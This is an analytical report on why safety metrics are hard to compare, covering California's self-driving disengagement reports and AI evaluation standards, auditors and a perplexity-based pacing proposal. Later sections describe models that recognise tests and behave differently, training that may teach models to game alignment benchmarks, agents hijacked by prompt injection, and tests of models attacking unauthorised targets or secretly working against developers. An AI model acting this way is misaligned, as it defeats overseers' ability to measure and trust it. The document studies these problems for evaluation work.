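Companies had considerable leeway in such decisions, as Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018) pointed out. Some later used simulations to work out what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Suppose a company's drivers took over 50 times in 100,000 miles, and simulations suggested that 45 of those takeovers were unnecessary. The company could report one disengagement per 2,000 miles if it counted them all, or one per 20,000 if it counted only the other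 five. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* says that each team had its own definition, which made the numbers almost meaningless.

A low count of takeovers could mislead even if every company used the same definition. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will probably need fewer takeovers than one that tests in a crowded city centre. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, said the measure was pushing companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Cruise's drivers also sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users. The measure could discourage caution, since a company could improve its figures by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

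Companies criticised the measure but also competed on it. Vogt had earlier predicted that Cruise would reach first place.

The self-driving company Waymo (2019) announced that it had cut its rate to one disengagement per 11,017 miles. A year later, according to Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, it tweeted that the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology. Chris Urmson, a co-founder of the self-driving company Aurora, objected that the numbers meant little without a clear definition, according to a report that MacDailyNews (2020) reposted.

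The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has itself been inconsistent about the definition. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, although the regulation covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) says that the department did not design the reports for comparing companies. The reports also left out cars in commercial service, which by then did much of the driving.

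### What California changed

The California DMV first tried to tighten the definition. Its April 2025 proposal, set out in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), would have required companies to report every month, using standard categories. They would have had to count takeovers even if a simulation later suggested they were unnecessary, but not takeovers that were part of a planned test.

The industry collectively opposed this proposal, arguing that disengagements were no longer a meaningful measure of safety. The California DMV agreed to drop disengagements altogether, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The companies had a reasonable case, since a takeover can be a sign of a careful driver. But the proposal they defeated would also have removed much of their freedom to decide what to count.

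The new rules, which the state adopted on 28 April 2026, replace disengagements with several narrower measures. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the main ones:

- **System failures**, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the car from driving reliably.
- **Immobilisations**, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it.
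- **Hard braking** during testing, when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
- **Crashes and total miles driven**, including by cars in commercial service.

Hard braking leaves the least room for interpretation, because a car's instruments can measure it. But the DMV narrowed this measure too, from all public roads in its first proposal to only those with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour in the final rule. Identifying system failures still requires judgement. If a driver takes over because the car is about to make a bad turn, the company has to decide whether the car malfunctioned.

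The mileage requirement could make crash rates easier to compare. As of July 2026, Waymo was the only company that voluntarily shared the mileage researchers needed to calculate these rates, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Comparisons with human drivers will remain difficult, because people report only about half of their crashes.

### Who wrote the rules and who enforced them

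| | Who wrote the definition | Who checked the results | What a violation could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC | Member companies | Certified auditors before publication; the council after a challenge | Removal of the result, a retraction order or a fine |
| SPEC | The industry group | SPEC, which added its notes after publication | A public note on the result and a ban on the optimisation |
| MLPerf | The industry consortium | Competitors before publication; an investigator after a serious challenge | Correction, a move to the open division, or withdrawal |
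| California's disengagement reports | The state | The reporting rule required no outside check | Suspension or loss of the permit to test |

California could impose the harshest penalty, but it was too blunt for disputes about counting. Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and according to the Assembly's paper it acted against only two companies, both after crashes. One was Cruise, which lost its permit after claims that it had misrepresented a crash by pausing a video before the part where its car dragged a pedestrian. The DMV can now impose smaller penalties, such as limits on a company's fleet size, driving area or speed, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

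The computing groups had milder penalties but better access to evidence. A TPC member could read a competitor's full disclosure report, and an MLPerf entrant can inspect a competitor's code. Self-driving companies had no comparable way to check whether a rival was counting the right takeovers.

The change from DebitCredit to TPC-A is the best evidence that enforcement matters, because the two tests were similar but only TPC-A was backed by an organisation. But the claim that reporting improved comes from that organisation, and nobody seems to have retested the systems to find out how much it improved.

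Competitors have the expertise to find each other's violations and a commercial reason to report them. They have less reason to object to a practice that benefits them all, such as an easy test. A consulting firm, not one of Oracle's competitors, made the complaint that led the TPC to ban benchmark specials.

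## What common vocabularies exist for AI evaluations, and what do they leave open?

AI safety testing has no equivalent of the TPC. No organisation owns a specification for how developers must produce a safety result, and none can remove a bad result from an official list. Governments, researchers and the developers themselves have instead written guides, taxonomies and reporting formats. Most of these define terms or list what a report should contain, but give much less guidance on how to calculate a number or run a test.

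### The institutes' guide to automated tests

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is backed by more governments than any other guide. It has a glossary of 27 terms. A test item is a single question or problem, a trial is one attempt at it, and a testing run is a set of evaluations, the Network's term for what others call benchmarks. The Network warns in a footnote that others often use "evaluation" for the whole activity.

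The glossary's definition of a trial works well for a quiz, where the model makes the attempts, but it doesn't settle how to count trials in a prompt-injection test, where the attacker makes them. Suppose an attacker rewrites a malicious email nine times and the tenth version works. A tester could count ten trials and report a success rate of 10%, or count one trial and report 100%.

The Network also leaves the choice of metric to the tester. It suggests average accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk, and asks testers to document their choice. The FTC's 1974 rule for amplifiers similarly let sellers choose some test conditions as long as they disclosed them.

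The Network's advice on test protocols is more specific. It says testers who adjust prompts to get the best out of a model should use different questions for the final score, because the prompts may suit the original questions unusually well. As a starting point, it suggests experimenting on two to five questions, tuning the prompts on 70–80% of the set, and keeping 20–30% for the final score. This is hard with a small test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, which would leave only seven to ten for the final score. The Network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

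The Network also recommends preregistration, including a draft of the report. But it intended the guide for outside evaluators, and developers themselves run many of the tests reported in their system cards.

The guide covers only automated tests, in which no person judges each answer, and mostly tests of capability. That excludes much of a typical system card:

- Attack success rates for jailbreaks and prompt injections come from safeguard tests or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The guide excludes both, even when software does the testing.
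- Tests in which a model breaks into a simulated computer network are agentic. The Network says many of its practices apply to these tests but refers readers elsewhere for the details.
- Tests of whether a model stays within its authorised targets measure propensity, meaning how likely it is to behave in a certain way.
- Experiments on whether people plan a biological attack better with a model's help are human uplift studies.
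- A grade such as Anthropic's CB-2 or OpenAI's "High" is an interpretation of results.

The remaining tests are mainly sets of questions whose answers software can mark. The Network chose these because new outside evaluators will probably run them first, and it may cover other kinds later.

The guide builds on a 2026 draft from NIST, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). According to the Network, the draft gives more detail on agentic tests, such as how to set up the software around an agent and isolate it from other systems. The Network took three principles for designing a test protocol from the draft: comparable results, realistic test conditions, and controlled costs. These principles can conflict. A test that closely imitates one company's product may imitate another's poorly, and a cheap test may allow too few attempts to find a rare failure.

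The two documents also use different words for the same activity. What the Network calls "capability elicitation" is "performance optimisation" in NIST's draft.

### What counts as a safety evaluation?

Developers don't agree on the meaning of "safety evaluation" either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* uses the term for any test of a capability or behaviour that matters for safety. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) uses it more narrowly, for testing a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm "rather than measuring specific capabilities".

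A test of whether a model knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous is therefore a safety evaluation under the Forum's definition but not under Anthropic's, even though Anthropic helped found the Forum. The Network's guide excludes propensity tests, so almost none of the tests it covers would count as safety evaluations under Anthropic's definition. The difference would matter if a law or industry agreement required companies to publish "all safety evaluations" without defining the term.

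The Forum sorts tests by method and by purpose. The three methods it describes are benchmarks, red-teaming, and controlled trials that compare people with and without access to a model. The purposes it lists include testing a model's capabilities, testing its safeguards, and measuring how much it helps its users.

Testers may retrain a model or give it extra tools to find the most it can do, but they mainly try different prompts to check its safeguards. The Forum also wants capability tests to assume a realistic attacker, such as one who has stolen a model but has little computing power to retrain it. A tester who assumes a better-equipped attacker may get a higher score from the same model.

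These categories help readers avoid comparing a protected model with an unprotected one, but some important tests fit them poorly. For example, AISI turned off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers to see whether the model would attack targets it had no permission to attack. This test measured what the model would do, not the most it could do or how well the safeguards worked. The taxonomy's broad definition includes tests of behaviour, but its main categories describe capabilities.

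Neither organisation's definition specifies how to score an answer. Anthropic says a safety evaluation tests whether the model "did the right thing", and gives the example of a user who innocently asks for the appropriate dose of a drug. One developer might score a refusal as safe, while another might score it as a failure because the user may then guess the dose. The two developers would report different safety scores for the same answers, and both could say they had followed Anthropic's definition.

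Testers may not yet know which metrics are good, which is one reason not to standardize them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as still "relatively immature".

### STREAM and three system cards

Reporting standards call for developers to disclose their choices but don't require them to make the same ones. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on the Canadian government's website, recommends reporting a test's purpose and methods, the model's configuration, and the result's uncertainty and limits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* gives similar advice for biology. It recommends including one example question, with hazardous details removed, and describing the expertise of any people who took part.

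The most detailed of these standards is STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, charities and AI companies. They cite CONSORT, the checklist for reporting medical trials, as a precedent. Like CONSORT, STREAM covers how clearly a test is reported, not the quality of the test itself.

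STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as the separate sets for human and automated graders.

| Group | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | What result would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Construction and scoring | How many questions the test has and how the graders worked |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model the testers used and which safeguards were on |
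| Results | The uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Comparison | How well human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer wrote this down in advance |

The last criterion comes closest to trial registration, because developers meet it by committing to a plan before they see the results. But unless someone else holds the plan, readers have to take the developer's word for its date.

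STREAM lets developers leave out details that could help an attacker, as long as an independent body, such as a government AI institute, sees them and provides a statement for the report. Developers can therefore get credit for details they don't publish.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, which all three had helped to write, to score three system cards from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers scored each criterion independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

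OpenAI's system card for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. For the best-documented test in each card, Anthropic's card for Claude 4 met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed cards available at the time, so the average developer probably did worse.

The companies also left out different things. For one virology test, Google DeepMind reported the margin of error but not human experts' scores, while the other two did the reverse. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each at least partly met by at least one of the three cards. No card included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of the evidence that would have changed its conclusions.

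The same virology test, in which a model has to find problems in laboratory procedures, shows why such details matter. In the version OpenAI used, the model had to pick one correct answer from several, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

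OpenAI's result suggested that the new model was no better at a potentially dangerous skill, but the harder test showed an improvement of nine points. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 card, so the difference is not evidence that OpenAI chose the easier version to look safer. To follow STREAM, OpenAI would have had to say how its version differed from the standard one. That would have warned readers not to rely too much on the comparison, but it would not have given them the result from the harder test.

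Gemini's card compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini did, so that comparison may make Gemini look better than it was.

These scores do not show whether STREAM improved reporting, because all three cards came out before the standard did. Nobody seems to have published scores for later cards from the same companies. A study of later cards would need a comparison group to separate the standard's effect from that of new laws. The cybersecurity chapters of those cards might work as the comparison, because STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests. If those chapters improved just as much, the standard probably caused little of the improvement, unless developers had applied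 its advice there too.

### A path from a benchmark family to a metric

Evaluation Cards, the system behind the audit of about 102,000 AI results, is meant to show which results share a definition. Some of its data comes from Every Eval Ever, a common data format and public collection of test results, which has tools to convert results from several popular testing programs into that format. Its records have fields for settings such as the prompt template and maximum answer length, and for whether the model's developer, an outsider, or both together ran the test.

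The Evaluation Cards team found that people usually report three things: a model, a benchmark and a score. Reuel and colleagues give the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", which could refer to several different tests. Their system replaces the name "MATH" with a path of five levels:

1. **Family:** MATH, a group of related mathematics benchmarks.
2. **Composite:** the collection of tests published by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.
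3. **Benchmark:** MATH-500, one particular set of problems.
4. **Split:** the advanced mathematics part of that set.
5. **Metric:** accuracy, the share of problems the model got right.

A reader can now see that 99.4% is the accuracy on one part of one benchmark. If another source gives GPT-5 a lower score on "MATH", the reader can check whether that source used the whole benchmark or a different scoring rule before concluding that someone made a mistake.

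A similar path could help distinguish prompt injection results. OpenAI's rates for direct and indirect attacks would belong to different splits, and Anthropic's rates after one attempt and after 200 would be different metrics. But the path doesn't specify the test protocol, so GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 from two harnesses could share a path. The system flags differences in settings only where it has the data.

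The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the system, doesn't require anyone to fill in every field. According to Reuel and colleagues, long forms have put people off earlier reporting schemes, so the system automatically collects what it can and accepts incomplete records. The coalition doesn't estimate missing scores and treats an empty field as "a claim not made". Its guide asks developers to use each benchmark's standard splits and metric definitions, and to disclose any change of metric. A developer that ignores these requests loses only some credibility with readers who check.

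*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with almost the same name, reviews 68 papers on problems with evaluation reports and introduces a short summary sheet for each model. Its examples show that a common form can do little when the information is missing. The sheet for OLMo 2, an open model, gives only one safety result, a score of 80.6 on a test called Tülu 3 Safety, and lists the metric as "N.A." The sheet for Qwen3-4B-Base has no safety result at all.

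Dhar and colleagues also want each report to explain how outsiders can challenge it, who will respond and by when. Most of the other formats have no procedure for challenges, though one was central to the TPC's system.

Reuel and colleagues compare their own scheme with 15 others, including Model Cards, Data Cards, Audit Cards, BenchmarkCards and Eval Factsheets. Some cover different things and can be used together, but a developer can also choose the one that requires the least information.

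### What the EU's code requires

European rules go further, because they ask for tests of a certain quality. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security requires evaluations of the most capable models to have three qualities, according to the Network:

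- Internal validity, meaning that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test.
- External validity, meaning that the result also holds outside the test.
- Reproducibility, meaning that someone who repeats the test gets a similar result.

A developer can meet these requirements without using the same metric as its competitors. Two companies could allow attackers different numbers of attempts and both report sound, reproducible results. Regulators could object on grounds of external validity if a single-attempt figure is a poor guide to how attackers behave in practice.

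Dhar and colleagues point out that the AI Act also requires adversarial testing of these models. The Network's guide leaves out such tests, and the Act has no rule for how to count a successful attack.

| Scheme | What it fixes | Tests it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's guide | Basic terms and good practice | Automated tests, mostly of capability | Choice of metric; how to interpret results |
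| Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy | Names for types of test | Safety tests before release | Metrics, protocols and reporting |
| STREAM | What a report should contain | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Whether the test is any good |
| Evaluation Cards | Labels and a data format | Published results of all kinds | Which tests to run, and how |
| EU Code of Practice | Standards of scientific quality | Tests of the most capable models | Metrics and detailed protocols |

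### Outside evaluators with inside access

None of the guides and formats in the table includes a check of a developer's records. Since September 2026, companies have begun to arrange such checks separately. Anthropic and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. In its view, evaluators need expertise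 and independence, so they should not, for example, own shares in the company.

OpenAI has published its own principles for third-party assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) links to them and proposes a more specific design for assessing whether a model might secretly work against its developer. In this design, the developer states its safety claims, and evaluators inside the company try to verify or disprove them and report publicly. Apollo, which tests models itself, warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings.

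Checking claims in this way could expose false reporting even without a common vocabulary, because an evaluator can compare a developer's figures with the developer's own logs. But confirming a figure, like witnessing an engine test, doesn't make the result comparable with another company's.

Outside checks may become common before shared definitions do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three proposals in Congress, none yet law, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations. Until someone sets common rules, each auditor may have to use its client's definitions.

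### The plan for a standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the largest developers, have discussed writing common rules themselves. The Information reported the talks in September 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

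Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had apparently not launched it by early December.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The model for their planned standards authority is FINRA, the industry-run regulator of American brokerage firms. The comparison is incomplete, because FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine or expel its members, while the AI companies have not said what powers their body would have.

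Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up an AI safety body. The fullest account of its planned work is 李's Chinese-language article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on The Information's reporting. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises and set the standards for deciding which models need an evaluation.

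The founders were still debating whether the body should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some people involved in the plan doubted that the center had enough resources. No shared metric, such as a common attack success rate, appears in these accounts, though rules for outside testing could include one.

Membership was also unsettled in September. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be among the first companies covered, although the rules could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Critics feared the founders would write standards that made it harder for such competitors to enter the market. If those competitors stay outside, buyers will still have no common basis for comparing their safety results with the three founders' results.

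## Which lessons carry over to AI safety results?

Whoever writes common rules for AI safety results, whether the three companies' planned body or a regulator, can appeal to precedent. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. AI safety results have the fault that clinical outcomes, amplifier ratings and computer speeds once had. Figures with the same name come from different definitions and test conditions, and reporters can choose whichever suits them.
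2. Shared definitions corrected that fault in the other fields.
3. The conditions that made shared definitions work there can also be met in AI.

AI developers measure safety inconsistently. Even OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-injection rates count different things. There is less evidence that developers choose definitions to make their results look better.

The second premise claims too much. Drug trials and blood tests became more consistent, but reporters with something to gain often kept misreporting until someone set the test conditions or checked the results. Computer makers left out parts of the DebitCredit benchmark, and trial authors kept switching outcomes in journals that endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines. Definitions were still necessary to reduce false reporting, because nobody can point to a breach of a rule that doesn't exist. But inconsistency can shrink without an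 exact definition, as it did for HbA1c once laboratories could all test the same blood.

Precedent supports only the claim that shared definitions reduced misreporting where they came with a fixed test and an effective check. Even this claim may be too strong, because researchers mostly study the standards that people use. Hughes and colleagues, for example, found no study of uptake for most core outcome sets.

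The weaker claim depends more on the third premise. AI developers would need a test that is fair to every model and stays useful, some outside evidence of what the result should have been, and a checker who can see the records. All three are harder to get for AI models than for engines or amplifiers.

### Should every model get the same prompt?

EU rules can make every car follow the same pattern of speeds in a fuel economy test, because testers don't have to find the right instructions to reveal how efficient a car is. But a language model may have abilities that appear only with the right prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore distinguishes scoring every model's outputs with the same criteria, rubrics and graders from generating them with the same prompts and settings.

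The Network wants scoring always to be the same, since otherwise a gap between two models could come from the graders, but it allows different prompts when the aim is to find the most each model can do. That choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take the same test with two prompts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 70% | 50% |
| Second prompt | 55% | 75% |

A standard that prescribed the first prompt would put A 20 points ahead, but B would lead by five if each developer used its best prompt. If the test measured a dangerous skill, the standard prompt would understate B's ability by 25 points, yet B's developer could truthfully say it had followed the standard.

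A standard could instead fix the amount of elicitation effort, such as the hours of expert time or the number of prompts tried. It could also require two results, one with a common harness and one with the developer's own, as ARC Prize reports. Both approaches take more work than a single run. Equal effort is also hard to check, since a developer that wants a low score can spend its hours on unpromising prompts. For dangerous skills, an outsider would have to do some of the elicitation or at least read the record of it.

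### Training towards a known test

Computer makers tuned their products to the TPC's tests, and AI developers can likewise tune a model to a test, on purpose or by accident. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the model has memorised the answers to 40 of them from its training data. If it can answer half of the questions it hasn't memorised, it scores 70% instead of 50%. Similarly, a model can learn to resist the published attacks in a safety test but still fail against new ones.

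Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game these benchmarks. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

A shared test could make this worse, because the more buyers and regulators rely on one score, the more a developer gains by improving it. But developers can share a metric definition without sharing the questions. The Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has seen them. An independent body could keep a hidden set of questions, test every model on it, and publish the gap between each model's scores on the hidden and public questions. That gap would serve roughly the same purpose for AI as drivers' fuel logs did for cars.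 However, outsiders could not check the hidden questions for mistakes.

### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, even if the test is new to it. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and acted on that belief in 43% of audit transcripts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" as models improve (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

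Models' ability to recognise tests could greatly affect their reported rates of misbehaviour. Suppose a model recognises 43% of its tests and misbehaves in 2% of all its tests. If recognition always prevents misbehaviour, every case came from the other 57%, where the rate was 3.5% (2 ÷ 0.57). A second model might recognise 80% of its tests but misbehave just as often in the rest. The two models would be equally dangerous in real use, but the second's reported rate would be 0.7%, about a third of the first's, even if both developers used the same definition of misbehaviour.

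The share of tests a model recognises doesn't show whether recognition affects its behaviour. If it has no effect, the reported rate is the true rate. Comparing transcripts where the model did and did not recognise the test can mislead, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the most likely to elicit misbehaviour. A better experiment would keep the scenario the same and change only the clues that it is a test.

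Developers could agree to report, beside every figure on behaviour, how often the model recognised that it was being tested. They would also need to agree on how to define this rate, because Anthropic's 43% depends on the cutoff for the judge's scores, and a judge may miss a model that notices the test without showing it. Car regulators used fuel meters installed in cars to measure consumption on the road instead of relying on artificial tests. Records of ordinary use could similarly help measure common faults in AI models, but rare and catastrophic behaviour may never appear in them.

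### Results that developers cannot publish in full

Amplifier makers could safely print their test conditions on a specification sheet, but publishing the questions, prompts and answers from a test of a model's biological weapons skills might help someone build a weapon. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a group that includes researchers from 27 organisations argues that publication alone can't create well-founded trust, because companies have good reason to keep many details confidential. They want auditors to see those details and give full reports to company boards and sometimes regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Companies already give sensitive information to financial auditors and to security firms that test their defences.

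Developers can use a common metric while keeping dangerous test questions secret. They can publish how many attempts they allowed, which safeguards were on and how they counted a success. Readers would still have to trust someone else's judgement of construct validity, because they couldn't see whether the questions resembled anything an attacker would need to know. They also couldn't tell whether an omission was justified or merely convenient. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company has "softened or withheld" negative findings.

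### Tests that wear out

The European driving cycle lasted until 2017, and the 1994 list of arthritis outcomes was still useful decades later. AI tests stay useful for much less time. When MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was released in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can hardly exceed 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, were nearing their limit barely a year after its release, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

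SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that it was no longer a useful measure, because models had seen some of the tasks in training and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Even while the test was in favour, companies ran it differently, with OpenAI using 477 of the tasks and Anthropic using all 500 from Claude 4 onwards. A common rule about which tasks to run would have made those scores comparable, but it would not have fixed the faulty checks.

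A test on which all models score near the maximum is a particular problem for safety, because it can't show whether a new model is slightly or much more dangerous than the last one. While models still fail at a dangerous task, a low score is some evidence that they lack the skill.

A committee that took three years to agree on one test might therefore publish it just as it stopped being useful. It might do better to standardise practices that last longer, such as how to count attempts and which safeguards to disclose. It could also connect old tests to new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many benchmarks on one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. For example, if one model scores 50% on an old test and 20% on a new one, the new test is probably harder. A later model that scores 50%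 on the new test is then probably more capable than the first, even if it was never run on the old test.

Epoch AI uses this method for its Capabilities Index. Anthropic has its own version, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, few results connect the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Readers could easily confuse the two scores, even though the method is meant to make results comparable.

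### Is it too early for standards?

The Frontier Model Forum says that developers' tests of dangerous capabilities need to accurately measure what they are meant to measure. A large trial had linked HbA1c results to patients' health, but nobody has shown a comparable link between alignment scores and the risk that people lose control of powerful AI systems.

Cotra argues that the science of this risk is too young for anyone to verify safety claims cleanly. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies' claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to focus on producing and publishing more evidence. A metric fixed too early could lead companies to improve a number without reducing the risk. California's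 count of disengagements is a warning because it rewarded companies for testing in easy places. The state eventually dropped it.

The Network warns of a related danger, that automated tests can lead testers to measure whatever software can easily score instead of what they want to know. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. That would reveal inaccurate scoring, but not whether the test measures the wrong thing.

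A common reporting rule can still require developers to state the model version, safeguards, number of attempts and failures, even if nobody knows which test best predicts harm. Such a rule would help produce the evidence Cotra wants. Cotra says that researchers at AI companies read their competitors' system cards to learn how they approach alignment and monitoring, but the cards rarely give enough practical detail. In the same essay, Cotra expects that reaching an acceptable level of risk in the long run will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally.

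The two positions conflict mainly over metrics that people will treat as targets. There is a strong case for waiting to adopt shared metrics for loss of control, because a wrong metric could create false confidence. The case is weaker for prompt injection, because if an email makes an agent send private files to a stranger, the agent has clearly failed. Researchers may disagree about which attacks to include, but they already know enough to require attack success rates for both one attempt and a hundred attempts.

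### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a metric for comparing developers and published its own figures for it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens:

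log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Lower log-perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" when they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

OpenAI tested 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, and published the figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68.

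Perplexity measures capability and doesn't directly measure safety, but Pachocki wants to use it to decide when more safety work must come first. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

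Some objections concern the definition and are fairly easy to answer. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 600-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token (log-perplexities) are 0.69 and 0.50. A limit on loss per token would make the second developer appear much closer to the limit. Dividing by characters gives both models 0.15. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. Without it, the comparison would have favoured OpenAI, which had proposed the measure.

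Developers would also need a common set of test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could make one fairly easily.

Construct validity is harder to fix. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives his comparisons of OpenAI's models. The o3 loss figure here comes from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

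| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
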